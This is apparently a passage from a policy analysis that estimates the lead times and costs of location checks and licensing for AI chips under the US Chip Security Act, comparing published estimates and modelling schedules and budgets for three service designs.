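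A chip network should take much less time and money to build than the test ban's monitoring network. Its operators can rent servers in cities instead of building stations on islands, and can move a server if a host country refuses it. But the network can locate a chip only if the chip is connected, has an intact key and answers the ping, while a nuclear explosion sends out signals whether or not the country responsible cooperates. The test ban organization can also share its data with every member. Chip owners would resist such sharing because locations and customer names are commercial secrets. A chip agreement would therefore need inspections from the first day, while the test ban network has operated for decades without them.

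## Putting the lead times and costs together

Published estimates suggest that chip governance could begin within six months to a year, and that location checks might cost under $1 million for several years. These figures mostly cover firmware and servers. Once the outside bodies are included, a location service for the example fleet would probably take about 15 months and cost roughly $15 million a year if a chip designer ran it, or nearly three years and roughly $25 million a year if a certified third party ran it with inspections. Full licensing would take nearly four years and cost roughly $47 million a year. Time is a tighter limit than money, because these costs are small compared with the value of a million chips, which is $30 billion.

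### What the published estimates cover

The lowest estimate comes from the 2024 IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne, who expect a location system to cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They call their server prices extremely tentative. At those prices, 39 servers would cost between $290,000 and $880,000 over three years, so the total is plausible for the machines. It leaves almost nothing for staff, since the full $1 million would pay one engineer for about four years at the Congressional Budget Office's average of $240,000 a year. Brass and Aarne list the choice of operator and the oversight of the system as open questions, so they do not claim to have priced either.

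The news outlet Transformer gives under $1 million as the cost of rolling out a firmware update, but the IAPS paper gives that figure for a whole software-based system. Transformer also attributes to IAPS a need for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That price per server is roughly four to twelve times the one in the 2024 paper. At the higher price, even 39 servers would cost nearly $1 million a year.

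The six-month figure also comes from Transformer, which reports an IAPS estimate that designers could put existing location features into use in "as little as six months". This is a best case for features already in the chips. Critics who say chip changes take two to three years are talking about new hardware, so both estimates could be right.

Petrie's estimate of "within a year" for licensing firmware is also a best case. Petrie expects the work to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA put on some graphics cards in 2021, because licensing firmware doesn't have to recognize what a chip is computing. Within weeks of launching the first card with those limits, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed them. That episode supports Petrie's advice to have outside experts attack the firmware before release, and such testing takes time.

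| Estimate | Included | Assumed to exist | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024: under $1 million for several years | Landmark servers, hosting and maintenance | Chips that can sign replies, after a firmware update | Choice of operator, oversight, detailed key design |
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer: as little as six months | Use of location features already in the chips | Keys inside the chips | Setting up the outside bodies |
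| Petrie: within a year | Licensing firmware and its installation | Secure chip memory, a legal framework, a way to approve owners | Choice of license issuer |
| Scher and Thiergart: inspections at once, most other methods after years of research | Research and development of verification methods | Strong political will and access for inspectors | Enforcement |
| RAND, 2024: no date or price for a complete service | Designs for licensing and for limits on links between chips | A licensing authority | Setting up that authority |
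| CSET, 2026: "feasible but non-trivial cost" | Ping-based checks and physical inspections | An entity that knows each chip's intended location | Chip licensing |

Most of these papers aimed to assess a mechanism, and leaving out the institutions was a reasonable way to limit the work. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues surveyed possible mechanisms in a report published by RAND, a research organization, and Petrie designed one of them in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* states that it covers verification and self-reporting, not enforcement.

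CSET comes closest to pricing a working system, because it compares pings with inspections and considers who should run the servers. Its description, "feasible but non-trivial", is consistent with the budgets below. AI Frontiers quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, as expecting little work for NVIDIA, but warns that BIS may struggle to use the results without more staff.

### How the parts combine

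Tasks that must be done in sequence have lead times that add up, while tasks done in parallel take as long as the slowest one. Suppose BIS waits 9 months for funding and then spends 15 months recruiting and training inspectors, while a contractor needs 26 months from the start to deliver a landmark network. The inspectors would be ready in month 24, but the service could not open until the network was ready in month 26, so training the inspectors faster would not open it any sooner.

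The same rule makes delays likely. If a service needs five components, and each has an independent 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all five are on time is

0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.33

or about one in three. For an 80% chance that the whole service opens on time, each component would need a chance of nearly 96%.

Components of the same government program are rarely independent, however. A late budget would delay the register, the inspectors and the license issuer together. If *c* is the chance of a shared delay that makes all five late, and each component still has an 80% chance of being on time overall, the chance that all five are on time is

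(1 − *c*) × (0.8 / (1 − *c*))<sup>5</sup>

| Chance of a shared delay | Chance that all five components are on time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 80% |

Shared delays improve the odds that everything is on time, because the components tend to be late together rather than separately. That holds only if the 80% already allows for the shared delay. Suppose each manager gives an 80% chance on the assumption that Congress provides the money on time, and there is a 30% chance that it won't. The chance that everything is on time is then 0.7 × 0.33, or 23%. Leaving out the shared delay is the more likely mistake, since the head of a software team will tend to forecast the software and assume the money will arrive on time.

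### Three schedules

The schedules assume that the Chip Security Act becomes law on December 31, 2026, and start that day. The table lists the inputs in months. Few of them come directly from a published figure or a dated event.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer waits for Commerce to say what it wants | 0 | 3 | 7 | High sourced (day 210 in the June amendment); others assumed |
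| Federal money arrives | 0 | 9 | 15 | Middle sourced (start of fiscal 2028); others assumed |
| Extend the designer's certificate service | 6 | 9 | 12 | Assumed, from NVIDIA's record |
| Set up an independent certificate authority | 12 | 24 | 30 | Assumed; high is close to Let's Encrypt's 31 months |
| Designer builds a landmark network | 9 | 12 | 18 | Assumed |
| BIS writes standards and chooses a landmark contractor | 6 | 9 | 12 | Assumed |
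| BIS signs the contract | 1 | 2 | 2 | Assumed |
| Contractor builds the network | 12 | 15 | 18 | Assumed |
| Open a basic register | 9 | 11 | 12 | Assumed |
| Open a register that includes resellers and repairers | 18 | 24 | 30 | Assumed |
| Set up revocation and appeals | 9 | 11 | 12 | Assumed |
| Recruit and train inspectors | 12 | 15 | 18 | Hiring, clearance and course times sourced; overlap assumed |
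| Congress passes a licensing law | 0 | 12 | 20 | High sourced (the Chip Security Act since May 2025); others assumed |
| Write and install licensing firmware | 12 | 18 | 24 | Low sourced (Petrie); others assumed |
| Open a license issuer | 9 | 13 | 17 | Hiring time sourced; workload assumed |
| Test the third-party service as a whole | 1 | 2 | 3 | Assumed |
| Test licensing as a whole, with a trial year in the middle and high cases | 3 | 12 | 18 | Assumed |

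A designer can pay for its own work, so the designer-run service doesn't have to wait for the federal budget. In the middle case, the designer starts in month 3 and takes a year to build the landmark network. During that year, it also extends its certificates, opens a basic register and sets up revocation. This assumes one designer made all the chips and the chips already support attestation. A designer with no attestation service might not be ready until month 27.

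For the third-party service, BIS writes the standards and chooses a contractor while it waits for the money. The contractor delivers the network in month 26. The designers supply the certificates, and the inspectors are ready in month 24. The full register takes the longest. It needs 24 months after the money arrives in month 9, so it opens in month 33. Two months of joint tests bring the total to 35 months. The contractor could start checking chips against the basic register about nine months earlier, around month 26.

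Full licensing needs all of this plus an independent certificate authority, licensing firmware and the license issuer. The middle case assumes that Congress passes a licensing law with the next annual defense bill, in month 12, and that funding arrives nine months later. The issuer then opens in month 34 and signs trial licenses for a year before a missing license can stop any chip. The low case requires BIS to rely on its existing powers, find funding immediately and skip the trial year, which would be reckless with a million chips.

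| Service | Low | Middle | High | Step that sets the middle date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer-run location checks | 9 months (September 2027) | 15 months (March 2028) | 25 months (January 2029) | Building the landmark network |
| Third-party location checks with inspections | 20 months (August 2028) | 35 months (November 2029) | 48 months (December 2030) | Bringing resellers and repairers into the register |
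| Full licensing | 22 months (October 2028) | 46 months (October 2030) | 70 months (October 2032) | Opening the license issuer |

The middle dates are optimistic for services with many parts. Under full licensing, the middle dates for the register, the certificate authority and the issuer all fall in month 33 or 34. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by then, the chance of all three being ready would be only 12.5%.

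Only the low case for the designer-run service meets the Act's probable first deadline at the end of 2027. Commerce could still meet that deadline with audits or company declarations.

### Three budgets

Each cell below gives a low, middle and high figure in millions of dollars. Where an earlier estimate was a single number, the high figure is 50% above that number, because costs are more likely to exceed an estimate than to fall below it.

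| Component | Set-up | Per year | Sourced or assumed | Services that need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended designer certificates | 2 / 3 / 4 | 2 / 2.5 / 3 | Pay sourced; staffing assumed | Designer-run, third-party |
| Independent certificate authority | 6 / 7.5 / 9 | 4.5 / 5.3 / 6 | Pay sourced; staffing assumed | Full licensing |
| 120 landmark servers, run by the designer | 2.6 / 2.7 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.7 / 3 | Server prices and pay sourced; staffing assumed | Designer-run |
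| 120 landmark servers, run by a contractor | 2.6 / 2.7 / 2.8 | 4.9 / 5.2 / 5.5 | The same, with an assumed fee | Third-party, full licensing |
| Register | 4.1 / 4.1 / 6.2 | 4.6 / 4.6 / 6.9 | Pay sourced; staffing assumed | All three |
| Revocation and appeals | 1.7 / 1.7 / 2.6 | 1.5 / 2.7 / 4.1 | Pay sourced; staffing assumed | All three |
| Inspections | 4 / 4 / 10 | 8 / 8 / 24 | Pay sourced; visits and travel costs assumed | Third-party, full licensing |
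| License issuer | 12 / 15 / 18 | 8 / 18.5 / 29 | Pay sourced; workload assumed | Full licensing |
| Ten BIS employees for rules and paperwork | None | 2.4 / 2.4 / 3.6 | Low and middle sourced; high assumed | All three |

The totals for the example fleet are as follows.

| Service | Set-up | Per year | Per chip per year | Set-up plus five years, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer-run location checks | $10 / 12 / 16 million | $13 / 15 / 21 million | $13 / 15 / 21 | $86 million |
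| Third-party location checks with inspections | $14 / 16 / 26 million | $23 / 25 / 47 million | $23 / 25 / 47 | $143 million |
| Full licensing | $30 / 35 / 49 million | $34 / 47 / 79 million | $34 / 47 / 79 | $269 million |

In the middle case, setting up the designer-run service and operating it for three years would cost about $56 million. Even 120 landmark servers at IAPS's prices would account for only $0.9 million to $2.7 million of that, or 2% to 5%, and most of the rest would pay for people.

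Opening an issuer sooner can cost more. Staffing it with 92 officers is the fastest and most expensive option. Using 26 officers instead saves $21 million a year but delays opening by about seven months.

Two prices could noticeably change the totals. If hosting costs the $25,000 per server that Transformer reports, 120 servers would add about $2.5 million a year. If each inspector costs as much as a BIS officer abroad, yearly visits to every site would cost $42 million instead of $24 million.

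The budgets leave out the designers' work on new firmware, the data centers' work on their firewalls, and companies' paperwork for the register, which would cost about $2.3 million a year. They also cover only one license signer. Two more signers, each with a five-person duty desk, would add $2.4 million a year.

Five years of full licensing would cost less than 1% of the price of the chips. But the yearly cost, $47 million, equals about a fifth of BIS's 2026 budget, so the money could be hard to get. The larger financial risk is a failure of the service. The 43-day stoppage considered earlier would cost owners $490 million in lost computing, nearly twice the five-year budget.

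### How well past projects predict the next one

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. The high figures above may also be too low, so they are not reliable upper limits.

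A common remedy is reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's duration from the record of similar projects instead of from its plan. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on data from real projects. It predicted cost and time better than the usual methods, which simulate a project's plan or extrapolate from its progress so far.

The method can still fail badly. Forecasters used 46 earlier rail projects to estimate an 80% chance that Edinburgh's tram line would cost no more than £400 million. The city spent £776 million on a shortened line that opened about three years late.

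Overruns vary especially widely among large computer projects. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 of these projects in 2011 and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one in six went far over, and on average these projects cost about three times their budgets and ran almost 70% over schedule. If the register ran 70% over schedule, the third-party service would be finished in month 52 instead of month 35, four months later than the high estimate.

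The comparisons used for chip governance are much weaker than a proper reference class. There are only a handful, from very different fields, chosen mainly because their dates are on record. They can't supply a probability, but they do suggest which estimates to distrust. Two organizations signed the DNS root in the month they had planned, while drug tracing, which depends on tens of thousands of companies, has overrun a ten-year plan by up to four years. The landmark network resembles the DNS project and the register resembles drug tracing, so the register's estimate should have the wider margin.

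### What would shorten the schedule

A change saves time only if it affects the step that sets the finish date. The table shows the effects of several changes to the third-party service, using the middle figures. The size of each improvement is an assumption.

| Change | Service complete | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 35 | – |
| Pilot the landmark software in advance, cutting the contractor's work from 15 months to 12 | Month 35 | 0 |
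| Write the landmark standards in advance | Month 35 | 0 |
| Publish the register's data formats in advance, cutting its lead time from 24 months to 18 | Month 29 | 6 |
| Provide the money at the start | Month 28 | 7 |
| All four | Month 20 | 15 |
| Start with five high-risk countries | Month 26 | 9 |

Landmark pilots and standards save no time on their own because the register takes longer. They can save time once funding and common data formats have sped up the register. An early pilot would help the designer-run service immediately. A designer that began work during the three-month wait could finish in month 12 instead of month 15, just in time for the first deadline.

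Pilots are cheap, too. Transformer reports that the demonstration on H100 chips used servers from Google Cloud Run, which anyone can rent. A pilot should mainly measure how many lawful sites the pings fail to confirm, which BIS would want to know before hiring inspectors. Brass and Aarne tried a strict version of the distance limit, which assumes that a signal might travel at the speed of light in a vacuum instead of in fiber. They found that it could fail to confirm a truthfully reported location more than half the time. If 500 of the example fleet's 1,000 sites each needed an extra visit every year, those visits would cost $8 million a year and double the smaller inspection budget.

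A public pilot would also give critics test results to examine. The R Street Institute complains that attaching the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill is inhibiting debate. Results from a few dozen data centers would inform that debate better than further estimates.

Reusing vendor systems brings the first results forward more than anything else in the table. In the middle case, the designer-run service is ready 20 months before the third-party one. That suits the testing period CSET proposes. The March 2026 text of the Act, as Rehman quotes it, also limits the first requirement to techniques feasible when the Act becomes law, which favors tools that already exist. NVIDIA has said it will keep checking shipments at customers' sites, according to Voltgrid News, so BIS might get some physical checks before its own inspectors are ready.

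The temporary arrangement could become permanent, because Congress may see less reason to pay for an independent tool once NVIDIA's is producing results. BIS could guard against this by setting an end date for the testing period.

Starting with high-risk exports shortens the schedule because fewer companies have to join. BIS could begin with the five countries covered by its November 2026 rule, where exporters already need licenses and BIS can attach conditions to them. If enrolling their resellers took one year instead of two, and the smaller landmark network took 12 months to build, the service could be complete in month 26. Getting inspectors in place would then take the longest, and BIS could save more time by moving experienced officers from other posts.

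Partial coverage also suits the purpose of enforcement. In Tavenner's interview, one of the CSET researchers said that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. NVIDIA's reported monitoring rule for its partners in Southeast Asia starts with a high-risk region.

BIS has tried something similar. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, describes a special authorization for data center companies that required them to show that their chips had stayed in the intended country. BIS named delay-based checks as one acceptable method. But in May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule that created this authorization, so the condition was never really tested.

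The same rule let each company in a middle group of countries buy up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without an export license, with no limit on the total for a country. rebuilding.tech valued that allowance at $42.5 million per company. A smuggler could have set up ten shell companies and bought 17,000 chips. If BIS starts with high-risk exports, it should therefore select them by destination and type of buyer, and include small orders from the start.
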